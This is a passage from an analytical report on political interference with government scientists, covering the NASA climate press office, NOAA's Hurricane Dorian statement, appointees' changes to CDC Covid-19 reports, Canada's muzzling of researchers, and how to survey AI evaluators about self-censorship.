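James Hansen, one of the best-known climate scientists in the United States, ran NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies. On 6 December 2005 he told a conference that the world needed to slow the growth of greenhouse gas emissions, adding that these were his own views. The same day, his institute posted figures suggesting that 2005 would be the warmest year in a century. Reporters began calling, and staff at NASA headquarters were angry that they had not had more warning.

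NASA's regulations gave journalists direct access to the officials they wanted to interview, but the press office had begun to insist on approving interviews in advance, having a press officer present, and offering each interview to the scientist's superiors first. When a National Public Radio programme asked for Hansen that December, Deutsch offered two of his managers instead. The programme wanted only Hansen, and NASA refused the request. Another headquarters press officer warned Hansen's staff of "dire consequences" if he took part.

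Senior press officials said they needed notice of Hansen's appearances so that they could answer questions, and wanted managers to handle questions about policy. The request for notice was reasonable, but the concern about policy questions does not explain why NASA refused the interview outright. It could have let Hansen discuss his research and sent a manager to talk about policy.

Despite the restrictions, Hansen gave about 20 interviews between December 2005 and February 2006, including, eventually, one with National Public Radio. A less famous scientist might have found it harder to ignore a threat from headquarters.

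The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform found that officials also chose which scientists spoke for the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the government's weather and ocean agency. In October 2005 a television programme asked for Tom Knutson, who expected global warming to make hurricanes slightly stronger over the following century. A Commerce Department press official wanted someone who attributed the recent increase in hurricane activity to natural cycles, and asked "why can't we have one of the other guys on then?" These scientists may all have given their honest opinions, but the public hears a biased sample if officials approve only some of them.

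### What the Inspector General found

NASA's Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, began investigating after 14 senators asked it to in September 2006. Investigators interviewed 59 people, read more than 10,000 pages and examined six computers. They assessed whether each allegation was more likely true than not, a lower standard than a criminal court uses.

Investigators concluded that the headquarters press office had "reduced, marginalized, or mischaracterized" climate science in its announcements, and had made at least some of its decisions for political reasons. Acosta and his superiors had blamed the edits on badly written, overly technical drafts. The investigators accepted that some drafts needed work, that scientists at headquarters had made some of the edits, and that some researchers exaggerated to attract attention. They still found the complaints more convincing,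 partly because the press office had often changed texts without consulting the scientists.

NASA's climate announcements fell from 48 in 2004 (6.5% of all its news releases) to 12 in 2005 (1.8%). One witness recalled Acosta saying in October 2004 that there were too many of them. The NASA Office of Inspector General found no direct evidence that anyone had acted on his remark, so the drop is consistent with the complaints but does not prove them.

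The inquiry found no sign that anyone had interfered with the research itself. Scientists continued to publish in journals and speak at conferences. In a separate audit, none of 287 authors at four NASA centres reported that managers had suppressed their own work or a colleague's. The public received a weaker version of findings that other scientists could read in full.

AI evaluators often lack this second outlet, so if an official softens the public summary of a test, outsiders may never see another account.

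Investigators also found no credible evidence that NASA's leaders or the White House had directed the press office. This finding is weaker, because they could not compel White House staff to talk, and the White House science office never granted the interviews they requested. They also heard that in June 2003 Mahone had cancelled an announcement about possible damage to the ozone layer from hydrogen fuel, which the president was promoting. A press officer who was on the call said Mahone did so after speaking to the Council on Environmental Quality, where Cooney worked. Another witness said Mahone had spoken to the White House science office. Mahone did not remember the episode but said it could have happened.

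NASA's lawyers objected that the Inspector General had been unfair to senior press officials. Two days after the findings came out, NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, said he had "full confidence" in David Mould, Mahone's successor, according to SpaceNews.

### The leak, the complaint and the new rules

Both episodes became public because insiders went to the New York Times. Piltz resigned from the climate research programme in 2005 and gave the newspaper drafts with Cooney's handwritten changes, which it reported that June. It published Hansen's complaint on 29 January 2006. NASA's leaders told investigators that they first heard of the problem from that article. The disputes had been going on for more than a year, but none of the scientists had complained through a formal procedure.

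Within a week, Griffin said that press officers must not alter scientific information, and on 30 March he issued a new NASA policy. Press officers may still edit for clarity, but their editing "shall not change scientific or technical data". Scientists may talk to reporters about their work and draw conclusions from it, though they should tell their managers and must label personal views as their own. They can also appeal edits. By the end of 2007, the Inspector General had received no complaints of suppression under the new policy.

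The new policy covered only NASA, and it could not have stopped Cooney, who worked in the White House and was editing other agencies' reports. A 2007 survey of federal climate scientists suggested that similar pressure existed outside NASA, and many other agencies later adopted scientific integrity policies.

### Why the marked-up drafts mattered

The House committee obtained more than 27,000 pages, including drafts with Cooney's handwritten edits, so nobody had to rely on a scientist's memory of the original wording. Cooney confirmed under oath that he had written the note about changes that "must be made". The drafts showed what had changed, and the emails around them revealed much of the reasoning. Whether the edits were fair remained in dispute, since Davis read the same documents and defended them.

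NASA's investigators made three requests for the routing sheets that recorded who had changed each climate announcement. They received 20 sheets, none of them from April 2004 to April 2005, a period that included the presidential election. As a result, they left at least six alleged delays out of their findings. They also could not determine who had changed the title of a 2004 announcement from "Cool Antarctica May Warm Rapidly this Century" to "Study Shows Potential for Antarctic Climate Change".

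A single surviving record could contradict an official's denial. Acosta denied receiving an email in which a colleague had recorded instructions from him and Mould to monitor Hansen. Investigators searched his computer and found that the email had arrived and that someone using his account had forwarded it for advice.

Officials knew that written records could cause trouble. When Cooney learned in May 2003 that the EPA would drop its climate section, he told colleagues and added, "Please do not discuss by e-mail". Hansen told the committee that most people who interfere with science "won't make the mistake of putting the thing on paper". If he was right, the lack of a marked-up draft from an AI safety institute is only weak evidence that nobody has softened its findings.

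## Hurricane Dorian and the CDC's Covid-19 reports

Emails and text messages from officials in Trump's first administration show how the Commerce Department made a weather agency criticise its own forecasters in 2019, and how health department appointees tried to change reports on Covid-19 in 2020. Officials contradicted the forecast after it was public, whereas the health appointees wanted most of their changes made before publication.

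### Six days in September 2019

The National Weather Service is part of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which, like NIST, belongs to the Commerce Department. The department's Office of Inspector General interviewed 26 people, including the commerce secretary, for the fullest account of what happened, *Evaluation of NOAA’s September 6, 2019, Statement About Hurricane Dorian Forecasts* (2020).

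On the morning of 1 September, Trump tweeted that Alabama was among the states that would "most likely be hit (much) harder than anticipated" by Hurricane Dorian. Alabama had stopped its regular briefings on the storm the day before because the forecast track had moved away. Twenty minutes after Trump's tweet, the Weather Service's office in Birmingham tweeted that Alabama would "NOT see any impacts from #Dorian". People had been phoning the office to ask about the hurricane, and four of that morning's six calls came before Trump's tweet. The forecasters on duty testified that they had not seen his tweet when they posted theirs, and investigators found nothing to contradict them.

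By Monday the Weather Service's leaders had told NOAA's leaders that the Birmingham office had been responding to worried callers, not to the president. NOAA did not explain this to the public. Julie Roberts, NOAA's communications director and a political appointee, later told investigators that it was "a White House story".

Press interest was fading by Tuesday, but on Wednesday Trump showed a NOAA forecast map that someone had altered with a marker. The track on NOAA's own map had never included Alabama. Neil Jacobs, an atmospheric scientist and NOAA's acting head, looked for something that could have led Trump to mention the state. He found a different map, which gave part of Alabama a 5–20% chance of winds above 39 miles per hour, and sent it to the White House staff who briefed the president.

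On Thursday evening Mick Mulvaney, the acting White House chief of staff, phoned and then emailed the commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, who was in Greece. Mulvaney wrote that the Weather Service appeared to have "intentionally contradicted the president", and that Trump wanted "either a correction or an explanation or both". Ross offered explanations, which did not seem to satisfy Mulvaney. Ross then asked his own chief of staff, Michael Walsh, to handle the matter.

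Walsh began texting Jacobs and Roberts at about 1 a.m. on Friday 6 September. Later that morning they joined several Commerce Department officials at its headquarters to prepare a timeline. At some point the group began drafting a public statement instead, and most of those present could not or would not tell investigators who had decided this. David Dewhirst, a department lawyer, typed the text on his iPad. Jacobs, Roberts and two NOAA press officers said they had objected to criticising the Birmingham office and that the department had overruled them. Ross, Walsh and Dewhirst recalled no objection.

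NOAA released the unsigned statement that afternoon, hours after Dorian reached North Carolina. It said Birmingham's tweet "spoke in absolute terms" that were inconsistent with the best forecasts available at the time.

### An accurate criticism with a political purpose

The criticism was technically correct. The forecasters had ruled out "any" impacts, but on the morning of the tweet a small part of Alabama had a 5–10% chance of winds above 39 miles per hour. However, one of the forecasters told investigators that the office usually wants a probability of about 30–40% before it issues a watch, the lower level of alert. They also knew that the chance was falling. Someone deciding whether to evacuate relatives needed to know that the hurricane was not coming, and Jacobs himself called the objection "splitting hairs".

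Walsh and Dewhirst said they acted because forecasts must be accurate, but the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General did not find this credible. A forecaster in the Birmingham office had searched its many earlier posts and found no other that officials had challenged in this way. This correction also came five days late, after a call from the White House. As with many of the Bush-era climate edits, officials had used a true statement to give a misleading impression.

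### Who broke the rules and what happened to them

Investigators found no credible evidence that anyone had directly threatened to fire Jacobs, but they thought he could reasonably infer that his job depended on obeying. He said he had three options: resign, refuse and perhaps be fired, or stay and make the statement less harsh. He stayed because he believed the department would put out a worse one without him, and he said he would do the same again.

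Nobody can check how much the statement improved between drafts, because Dewhirst typed over the text in a notes app and kept no earlier version. Jacobs recalled that the first version was "just ripping" Birmingham, while Dewhirst said the drafts were similar in character. Roberts had also deleted text messages about the statement, and investigators found her explanation unconvincing.

The inspector general, Peggy Gustafson, held Walsh and Dewhirst significantly responsible for turning what might have been a harmless request for an explanation into a public rebuke. After four complaints, NOAA had asked the National Academy of Public Administration to judge whether anyone had broken its scientific integrity policy, and Gustafson did not judge that question herself. The academy's panel had to decide whether a violation was more likely than not.

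The panel upheld two of three complaints against Jacobs and Roberts. It concluded that they had engaged in misconduct "intentionally, knowingly or in reckless disregard" of the policy, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NOAA’s Jacobs Cited for Scientific Misconduct in Sharpiegate*. One violation, according to NOAA's decision memo, was that they failed to let the Birmingham forecasters review the statement criticising the forecasters' work.

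The panel also concluded that the statement was "not based on science" and that senior Commerce officials appeared to have driven it, according to The Hill's *Report finds NOAA ‘sharpiegate’ statement ‘not based on science’ but political influence*. But the panel's task was to judge NOAA's staff, so the officials who had insisted on the statement's worst sentence were outside its scope. The two people it held responsible were among those who said they had argued against that sentence.

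Jacobs denied breaking the policy. NOAA accepted the findings, but the panel had not recommended any punishment. NOAA's acting chief scientist, Craig McLean, publicly regretted that omission, according to AIP. Trump had nominated Jacobs in January 2020 to run NOAA permanently. By June 2020, Dewhirst had left the department and Roberts had moved to another part of it, but the inspector general did not describe either move as a penalty.

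The department was also slow to allow publication of the report on its conduct. Gustafson sent Ross her report on 26 June 2020 and planned to post it three days later. According to Government Executive's *IG* (2020), she complained on 1 July that the department had "delayed, thwarted and effectively estopped" (blocked) publication, and the department denied it. The report came out on 9 July, the same day as CNN's *Watchdog blasts Commerce Department for siding with Trump over erroneous Hurricane Dorian* (2020).

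The Weather Service's leaders were quicker to defend their staff. The day after the statement, they sent all employees a message supporting the integrity of the forecasts, without asking NOAA or the department for approval. Two days later, their director praised the Birmingham office at a conference, where its forecasters received a standing ovation. Even so, one forecaster had briefly asked to stop doing operational work, and another employee had begun to worry about being in trouble "for doing my job". Gustafson warned that the rebuke could make forecasters hesitate over future safety messages. If they did, the department would have caused self-censorship even though it had not changed any forecasts.

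### How the CDC's weekly report is produced

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes much of its research in the *Morbidity and Mortality Weekly Report*, a peer-reviewed journal. Authors submit articles and agree on the wording with the journal's editors. Before the pandemic, officials outside the CDC had no part in this and did not even see summaries in advance. Anne Schuchat, the agency's second-in-command, called the arrangement a "firewall" between the editors and politicians.

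The health department, which oversees the CDC, began to breach the firewall in May 2020. Schuchat had written an article about how the government had responded to the coronavirus in January and February, and senior officials thought it gave the administration too little credit. The White House chief of staff, Mark Meadows, phoned her, the first time anyone in his job had done so in her 33 years at the agency. The health secretary, Alex Azar, phoned the CDC's director, Robert Redfield. According to two of Redfield's senior aides, Azar warned that if the CDC did not "get in line", his department would take over approval of the journal's articles.

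The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, a House panel led by Democrats, found from documents and interviews that the CDC then added political appointees to the list of people who received summaries of forthcoming articles. The new recipients included Michael Caputo, a Trump ally with no background in public health who ran the department's press office, and his adviser Paul Alexander. Alexander, who had a research background, made most of the demands for changes.

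### "Hit pieces on the administration"

Alexander believed that CDC scientists were writing to damage the president. On 8 August 2020 he told Redfield and others by email that the agency's articles were "hit pieces on the administration", timed to affect the reopening of schools. He wanted the CDC to amend or withdraw an article on the risks to children, and to stop publishing the journal until it accepted his terms: "Nothing to go out unless I read and agree with the findings".

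He also complained on scientific grounds that the articles were incomplete and their conclusions sometimes did not match the data. Any journal can make that mistake, and an independent review could have checked whether this one had. But Alexander wanted to "tweak" the articles himself, and his emails repeatedly gave political reasons. He warned that the media would use a health alert to "blame the administration", and said of one set of CDC talking points that he was helping to showcase Caputo's work "for this great President".

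In December 2020, the subcommittee's chairman, James Clyburn (2020), wrote to Azar and Redfield that appointees had tried to alter or block at least 13 reports. By October 2022, the subcommittee had raised the count to at least 19 (18 articles in the journal and one health alert to doctors). It concluded that appointees had succeeded in altering or delaying at least five, but did not say which. Its list includes seven that changed or came out late.

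| Subject | What appointees did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Health alert on an inflammatory syndrome in children | Caputo told colleagues to hold it | Released a day later |
| Early spread of the virus in the US | Alexander objected to the title | CDC added the word "Limited" to the title |
| Prescriptions for hydroxychloroquine | Alexander asked if this was the article "we were shelving" | Due 30 June, published 4 September |
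| Outbreak at a summer camp in Georgia | Alexander objected to a reference to schools | CDC removed the reference and published two days late |
| Children in hospital with Covid-19 | Alexander sought changes | Published a week late |
| Journal article on the inflammatory syndrome | Alexander sought changes | Published a week late |
| Outbreak that began with a 13-year-old | Brett Giroir, a senior health official, suggested a new title | CDC changed the title |

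The hydroxychloroquine article was delayed the longest, by more than nine weeks. Trump had called the drug a "miracle" treatment, and the article reported that prescriptions in March 2020 were 80 times as high as a year earlier. Alexander's question suggests a plan to suppress the article, but the subcommittee did not quote an order to hold it. The shorter delays could have had ordinary causes, which may be why the subcommittee counted five successes rather than seven.

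Like the edits to climate reports, the new title of the report on early spread made a finding sound less serious by adding one word. Redfield sent Caputo the revised draft himself and asked whether he had more comments.

### The Georgia camp report, from draft to publication

In July 2020 the CDC was preparing an article on an outbreak at an overnight camp in Georgia. The opening sentence mentioned schools and universities. On 27 July Alexander complained to the editor-in-chief, Charlotte Kent, about the summary he had received. He thought the authors wanted readers to apply the camp's experience to schools, in order to attack the administration's plans to reopen them.

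Redfield also sent comments. Kent then told Alexander that the CDC had rewritten the opening sentence in response to "thoughtful comments from CDC leadership and you", and that the sentence no longer mentioned schools or universities.

On 28 July, Nina Witkofsky, whom the White House had placed at the CDC as an adviser to Redfield, sent the full draft to Alexander and other department officials. This broke the agency's rule against sharing drafts. Alexander replied that he couldn't see "anything positive being said".

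The article was due the next day, but Redfield and the department postponed it to 31 July, when Redfield was to testify to the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis. It appeared about 15 minutes after the hearing ended. Kent told investigators that the article was delayed because of Redfield's testimony. In a press release, the subcommittee quoted her as saying there were "some very important things that they wanted to convey" at the hearing. Redfield said he did not really remember the reason for the delay and doubted that it had anything to do with his testimony.

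Meanwhile the department was preparing a newspaper article to rebut the central finding, that children could pass the virus to each other and to adults. Alexander told colleagues that the draft contained "very re-assuring information and even for the White House". The article went through several versions but does not seem to have been published.

Deleting the reference to schools left the finding intact but removed the clearest hint that the outbreak mattered for schools, in the weeks when officials were deciding whether to reopen them. An editor with no political motive might also have cut the reference, since a camp where children sleep in cabins is not much like a classroom. But Alexander described the change to Caputo as a "small victory but a victory nonetheless and yippee!!!" in an email that Clyburn (2021) quoted in a letter asking Alexander for documents.

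### The dispute over how much changed

The department insisted that Alexander's emails "absolutely did not shape department policy or strategy". The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Trump’s CDC changed coronavirus reports under political pressure, U.S. House panel finds* reports that Redfield told a Senate panel that "at no time" had anyone compromised the journal's scientific integrity. CDC officials also told the subcommittee that the journal had kept its integrity. Their claim fits the evidence if they meant that nobody falsified data or reversed a result, but appointees did influence titles, emphasis and dates.

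Republican staff dismissed the subcommittee's work as partisan, accusing Democrats in *Select Subcommittee Republicans’ Findings and Democrats’ Failures* (2022) of using it "as a hatchet against political adversaries". That is a reason to be wary of the subcommittee's adjectives and choice of quotations, but it does not explain away the emails. Redfield, who had served under Trump, also told the subcommittee that Alexander's messages were "inappropriate" and that he had asked Caputo to get rid of Alexander.

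Alexander's account of his own success isn't fully reliable either. On 30 August he told Witkofsky that the last two issues had been "more positive than usual" and suggested that she was having a huge impact, but two issues are a tiny sample and he had good reason to flatter an ally. If he was right, authors or editors may have started censoring themselves.

### What helped staff resist, and where they gave way

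The CDC's editors could point to a known rule that the health department's own press office did not clear scientific articles. Bill Hall, a senior career official in that office, cited it in June when he refused to let Alexander add wording to an article, because "that arena needs to remain an independent process". Alexander then went directly to the CDC, where Kent could turn down most of his demands because she and the authors still controlled the text.

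The CDC's advice to the public had no such protection. Redfield said the agency usually needed the White House budget office's approval to issue coronavirus guidance, and he acknowledged that officials had "compromised" several of these documents. In March 2021, under a new director, the CDC reviewed its guidance and found that people outside the agency had written or finalised some of it. One of those documents discouraged testing for most people without symptoms, even after contact with an infected person.

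Staff gave in mainly when pressure came through their own superiors. Redfield accepted the new mailing list, took part in changing two articles and helped delay one. The editors also followed an instruction to destroy evidence. After Alexander's email of 8 August, Christine Casey, one of the journal's editors, phoned Michael Iademarco, who supervised her boss, at about 2 a.m. She testified that he later told her to delete the email and said the order came from Redfield. Kent confirmed that Casey had passed on the instruction. Redfield denied giving it, and Iademarco did not recall doing so. Casey printed a copy of the email before deleting it.

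Publicity led to Alexander's removal from the mailing list after internal complaints had failed. On 9 September a Politico reporter asked the health department about him, and two days later Witkofsky had him taken off the list, though Caputo stayed on it. On 16 September the department announced that Alexander had left and that Caputo was taking medical leave.

The Birmingham forecasters needed a leak less, because anyone could compare their tweet with NOAA's statement and see that the agency had sided against its own staff. Readers of the camp article, however, learned that it had once mentioned schools only after Congress obtained internal emails, including the one in which Kent told Alexander about the deletion.

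American AI evaluations seem more like the CDC's guidance than its journal. If officials could tell CAISI to pause its reports in June 2026, its staff needed official permission to publish, and no editor like Kent had the final say.

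## Canada's controls on government scientists and what surveys can measure

Paul Alexander put his demands to the CDC in writing, but a scientist who drops a sentence to avoid such a demand leaves no email. Researchers usually have to ask scientists how often this happens. One of the largest attempts to do so took place in Canada in 2013, when critics were accusing the Conservative government of Stephen Harper, prime minister from 2006 to 2015, of "muzzling" its researchers.

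### Permission to give an interview

Scientists at Environment Canada, the federal environment department, once answered reporters' calls themselves. In November 2007 the department put its communications staff in charge of all interviews. *The Big Chill* (2013), a report by PIPSC, the largest union of Canadian government scientists, describes how scientists had to get advance approval from the media relations office, whose staff often sat in on the interview. Several other departments copied the arrangement.

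Accounts differ on who gave scientists permission to speak to the media. The union named media relations staff, and one scientist told the union that managers decided who would speak. The Society of Environmental Journalists, which twice urged Environment Canada to end its media policies, wrote that a politically appointed press officer had to agree. The difference matters because an appointee could have a political reason to refuse, while a career official might just be slow.

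The scientist who described the managers' role said approval took days and many emails and phone calls. Another said that if an undersea earthquake off the Canadian coast might cause a tidal wave, the government's expert would have to wait for permission to speak, and reporters would phone someone outside government who knew less. These are individual accounts, not official figures on delays.

Press officers supposedly sat in on interviews to keep reporters from quoting scientists out of context. The scientist who had complained about the delays could not recall any colleague being quoted out of context in 20 years.

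Scott Dallimore, a geoscientist at Natural Resources Canada, published research in *Nature* in April 2010 about a flood that happened 13,000 years ago. According to PIPSC, he could not give interviews about it. Since the research was unlikely to embarrass a minister, the case suggests that officials controlled interviews whatever the subject, and it is poor evidence that they were hiding bad news. Other cases involved more contentious topics. Kristi Miller could not publicly discuss her research on salmon, which had appeared in *Science*, and David Tarasick could not discuss his on the ozone layer.

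As at NASA a few years earlier, other scientists could read the research while the public heard less about it.

### The Information Commissioner's findings

In February 2013 the campaign group Democracy Watch and the University of Victoria's environmental law clinic complained to Suzanne Legault, Canada's information commissioner. Her office is independent of the government and oversees the public's right to official information. The Tyee (2015) reported that they submitted 128 pages of evidence. Writing a month before the 2015 election, it protested that the slow investigation had let the muzzling of government scientists continue. Legault finished the investigation in February 2018, almost five years after she began.

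She examined five scientific departments and agencies, covering the years 2002 to 2014. According to the Office of the Information Commissioner of Canada's *2017-2018 Annexes*, she found that the written rules were consistent with the public's right to information, and that the wording of the government-wide communications policy had not changed significantly since 2002. But she also found that the five bodies had not applied the rules in a way that met the public's need for information.

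Harper's government took office in 2006 and inherited much the same written policy from the Liberals, so comparing only the written policies would have missed the problem. The period Legault covered also includes some Liberal years, but National Observer (2018) reported her conclusion as one about Harper's government, and the pre-approval rule at Environment Canada dates from his time in office.

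Her findings are about access to scientists. None of them is that officials altered research.

### What changed after 2015

Justin Trudeau's Liberals won the October 2015 election and announced that scientists were free to speak. The government changed its policy so that experts could talk publicly about their own subjects without first being chosen as spokespeople, according to its *Canada's Commitment to Open Science*. In August 2016 all ministers and departments received letters repeating the commitment. The government also agreed to include the right to speak in the scientists' collective agreements and appointed a chief science advisor, Mona Nemer.

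In September 2017 Legault recommended that the advisor be independent of the government and responsible for ensuring that scientists could speak freely. The responsible minister, Scott Brison, replied that Nemer was already giving advice on guidelines for this. Legault also wanted departments to be required to collect data on how they released scientific information, including how they answered reporters. Brison said some departments already did so voluntarily, for example by tracking media calls and social media statistics.

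His answers did not fully meet either request. An advisor who helps write guidelines may not be able to make a department follow them, and a count of media calls does not show how many interviews came too late or never took place. National Observer reported that Legault thought the new government had not made "firm commitments" to fix the problem.

### What the union asked in 2013

PIPSC hired the polling company Environics Research Group to run its survey. In June 2013, Environics invited 15,398 scientists and other professionals to take part online, and 4,069 (26%) did. On speaking about their work, 90% disagreed with the statement "I am allowed to speak freely and without constraints to the media". Thirty-seven per cent said managers or public relations staff had stopped them from answering a question from the public or a reporter in the previous five years.

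In its most serious question, PIPSC asked how often various people had asked respondents, for non-scientific reasons, "to exclude or alter technical information or your conclusions in a federal government document". Six per cent answered "often" and 18% "sometimes", which add up to the 24% that the union publicised. Another 19% answered "rarely", 32% "never", and 25% said the question did not apply to them.

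The 24% includes scientists who received requests from managers, political staff, businesses, public interest groups or other departments, so it does not measure political interference alone. For managers and political staff alone, the figure was 19%. The question also had no time limit, so a long-serving scientist could have been reporting a request made before Harper took office. But PIPSC left out everyone who answered "rarely". If they are included, 43% had received at least one such request.

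Half the respondents knew of cases in which political interference had compromised health, safety or the environment. This doesn't show that such cases were common, because many colleagues could have known about the same one.

The government responded by praising its support for research, according to Global News. Legault's investigation gave the survey some independent backing. Her staff observed fear among the public servants they dealt with and considered it consistent with the "chill" the union had described, although those public servants were not a random sample either.

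PIPSC repeated the survey under the Liberals and published the results as *Defrosting Public Science*. National Observer reported that the numbers showed progress, but respondents said many managers had not fully accepted the new rules. One complaint was that "things continue as if there had never been an election".

### The people who did not reply

In 2013 the union invited 15,398 people to take its survey, and nearly three-quarters did not answer. Of the 4,069 who did, 24%, or about 977 people, said they had often or sometimes been asked to change a document. If they answered truthfully, the true share among everyone invited was between 6% and 80%. The lower figure assumes that none of the 11,329 non-respondents had the same experience, and the higher figure assumes that all of them did.

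| Assumed share among people who did not reply | Share of everyone invited |
|---|---|
| 0% | 6% |
| 12% | 15% |
| 24% | 24% |
| 48% | 42% |
| 100% | 80% |

The extremes are unlikely, but the survey alone cannot show which row is closest to the truth. PIPSC gave a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points, which covers only chance variation in a random sample, not any difference between people who reply and people who don't.

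The true figure could be well above 6%, because the people under most pressure may be the most afraid to answer. In the same survey, 86% doubted they could go public about a harmful departmental decision without censure or retaliation, and people with such doubts may not trust a promise of anonymity. But people with nothing to report may also ignore a survey about political interference, which would make 24% too high. A pollster could learn more by choosing a small random sample of non-respondents and trying hard to reach them.

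Self-censorship can also keep the number of reported requests low. If a scientist has already removed everything that might annoy a manager, the manager has no reason to ask for changes, and the scientist would truthfully answer "never". A low number of requests can therefore mean that scientists are free or that they are thoroughly intimidated, so a survey needs separate questions about self-censorship.

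### The American surveys

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, has asked about it directly. The table compares three of its surveys with the Canadian one. The group conducted the first in 2006 and published it in 2007 in *Atmosphere of Pressure*.

| Survey | Invited | Replied | Had received requests or pressure to change wording or content | Had censored themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
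| US climate scientists, 2006 | 1,630 | 279 (17%) | 21% (terms such as "climate change") | 14% |
| Canadian government scientists, 2013 | 15,398 | 4,069 (26%) | 24% (information or conclusions) | No published figure |
| US scientists at 16 agencies, 2018 | 63,248 | 4,211 (7%) | 18% ("climate change") | 20% (climate change) |
| US scientists at six agencies, 2022 | 46,616 | 1,828 (4%) | 26% (politically contentious words) | 23% |

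The percentages in the last column can't be read as a trend because the questions differ too much. In 2006 respondents could report "self-induced pressure" to change their research or reporting, either to fit agency policy or to avoid controversy. The 2018 statement was only about climate change, and respondents had to agree that they had avoided the subject or the phrase "climate change", with the qualifier "though I was not explicitly told to avoid them". The 2018 percentages also leave out agencies that do not work on climate change. In 2022 the question covered any politically contentious topic or term.

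Response rates were so low that the share of people who censored themselves could fall anywhere in a very wide range. In 2022, 401 people said they had censored themselves, which is less than 1% of everyone invited. If every non-respondent had done so too, the share would be 97%.

Response rates also fell sharply. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Surveys of Scientists at Federal Agencies* reports that almost 1,600 of nearly 5,500 EPA scientists replied to the group's 2007 survey. *Perceived losses of scientific integrity under the Trump administration* (Goldman, Carter and colleagues, 2020) suggests several reasons for the low response in 2018. Some officials at the EPA, NOAA and the Fish and Wildlife Service had told staff not to take part, although leaders at the first two had encouraged it. Some scientists feared retaliation. Others may have been tired of surveys or suspected that the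 email was a scam. The researchers also lacked job titles for some agencies, so they invited many non-scientists. They concluded that the results did not represent federal scientists in general.

Comparisons within a single survey are more useful. In 2018, 31% of EPA respondents said they had avoided the topic of climate change without being ordered to, compared with 5% at the CDC. Part of that gap must exist because the CDC does less climate work. But Goldman and colleagues found a similar pattern on a broader question, with 83% of EPA respondents agreeing that political interests were hindering science-based decisions, compared with 32% at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). All respondents received the same questions from the same sponsor in the same weeks, so sponsorship alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

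### What a sponsor can do to the result

A sponsor's name can affect who answers a survey. Scientists who share a campaign group's views may be keener to reply, as Goldman and colleagues, two of whom worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, acknowledged about their own survey. Members of a labour union who have a grievance may likewise answer its survey in the hope of getting something done about it. PIPSC had a direct use for the results, because it was asking the government for stronger protection for scientists who speak out.

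Sponsors also choose the questions. In 2006 the American campaign group asked about pressure to remove the words "global warming" but had no matching question about pressure to exaggerate the danger, so its survey could not measure the latter. STATS, a different organisation, did ask climate scientists about that, and 3% reported pressure from public officials or agencies to overstate the evidence (*Climate Scientists Agree on Warming, Disagree on Dangers*, 2008).

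The sponsor then chooses which number to publicise. The group announced that 150 scientists had experienced at least 435 incidents of political interference in five years. The total comes from a question in its *UCS Climate Scientist Survey Text and Responses (Federal)*, in which people ticked a range such as "1-5" or "more than 20". Adding up the lowest number in each range gives exactly 435, so the true total was probably higher. But the seven people who ticked "more than 20" account for 147 of the 435, about a third. The group's report also often combined what scientists had experienced with what they had noticed happening to others. For pressure to drop terms such as "climate change", combining the two raises the figure from 21% to 46%.

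Some results are more believable because they went against what the sponsor might have wanted. In 2018, 22% of FDA respondents disagreed that they could voice concerns without fear of retaliation, down from 36% in 2006. Several praised the agency's head, Scott Gottlieb, a Trump appointee, so their answers evidently reflected more than opposition to the president.

The Union of Concerned Scientists praised President Biden's record on science, but its *Getting Science Back on Track* (2023) reported about as much censorship in the 2022 survey, taken during his presidency, as under Trump. At the CDC, 36% of respondents said someone had asked or told them to omit politically contentious words, compared with 30% in 2018. The survey statement didn't specify a period, so some may have been remembering the Trump years. Others were clearly describing the present, including a CDC scientist who wrote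 that Biden's White House "continue[d] to interfere" with how the agency explained its decisions.

An employer's own survey can have the opposite bias, because staff may worry that managers will identify them. When the EPA surveyed its staff, 88% said they would feel comfortable reporting a breach of scientific integrity to a supervisor. In a survey of 16 agencies by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, only 42% said they would report a breach and trust their agency to handle it fairly (*Science under President Trump*, 2018). The questions differed, and it is easier to trust a supervisor than a whole agency, but who ran each survey may also explain part of the gap.

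### Asking the people who test AI

None of these surveys covered an AI safety institute. NIST was not among the 16 agencies surveyed in 2018 or the six surveyed in 2022, and the campaign group had listed no newer survey of federal scientists by July 2026. The American Society of Naturalists' *A technical report on the impacts of federal policies* (2026) describes a more recent survey, answered by almost 1,000 members of scientific societies, some of whom reported censorship of scientific terms and a reluctance to speak freely. But the respondents worked in ecology, evolution and marine science, and many were not government employees.

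How often AI evaluators censor themselves is therefore unknown. It would also be hard to measure, because an institute's staff is so small that a job title and length of service may be enough to identify a respondent.

A survey can protect people by using chance to hide their answers. Suppose an institute has 100 staff, 20 of whom have softened a finding to avoid trouble. The survey asks whether they have done this, and each person secretly tosses a coin before answering. Those who get heads say "yes" whatever the truth, and those who get tails answer honestly. On average 60 people will say "yes": all 20 who softened a finding, plus half of the other 80. Nobody can tell why a particular person said "yes", but a researcher who knows the method can estimate from the 60 that 20 people softened a finding.

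The coin flips make the estimate less precise because they won't split evenly every time. In a group of 100, the estimate could easily come out anywhere between 2% and 38%. That might be enough to distinguish a healthy institute from one whose staff are badly frightened, but not to detect a small change after a director's dismissal. The method also fails if people don't trust it enough to follow the instructions.

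The questions would need to cover a fixed period, such as the past 12 months, and separate orders from guesses about what a superior wanted. They should also cover pressure in both directions. Questions only about softened findings would miss a British evaluator who felt pressure to make a cyber risk sound worse, or an American one who felt pressure to make a Chinese model look weak.

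## Dismissals in US agencies and the rules that protect staff

In 2025 the Trump administration removed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after weak job figures, and the acting head of the National Intelligence Council after an assessment that undercut a deportation policy. Both cases are relevant to AI evaluators who wonder whether an unwelcome result could lead to someone's dismissal. Anyone can check the statistics the bureau published afterwards, but almost nobody can check the intelligence analysts' work.

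### The jobs report of August 2025

On 1 August 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which produces the government's monthly employment figures, reported that employers had added 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its earlier estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000, which meant hiring had almost stopped in those months. Within hours Trump announced on social media that he had ordered the dismissal of the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer. He claimed without evidence that the numbers were "RIGGED" to make him and the Republicans look bad.

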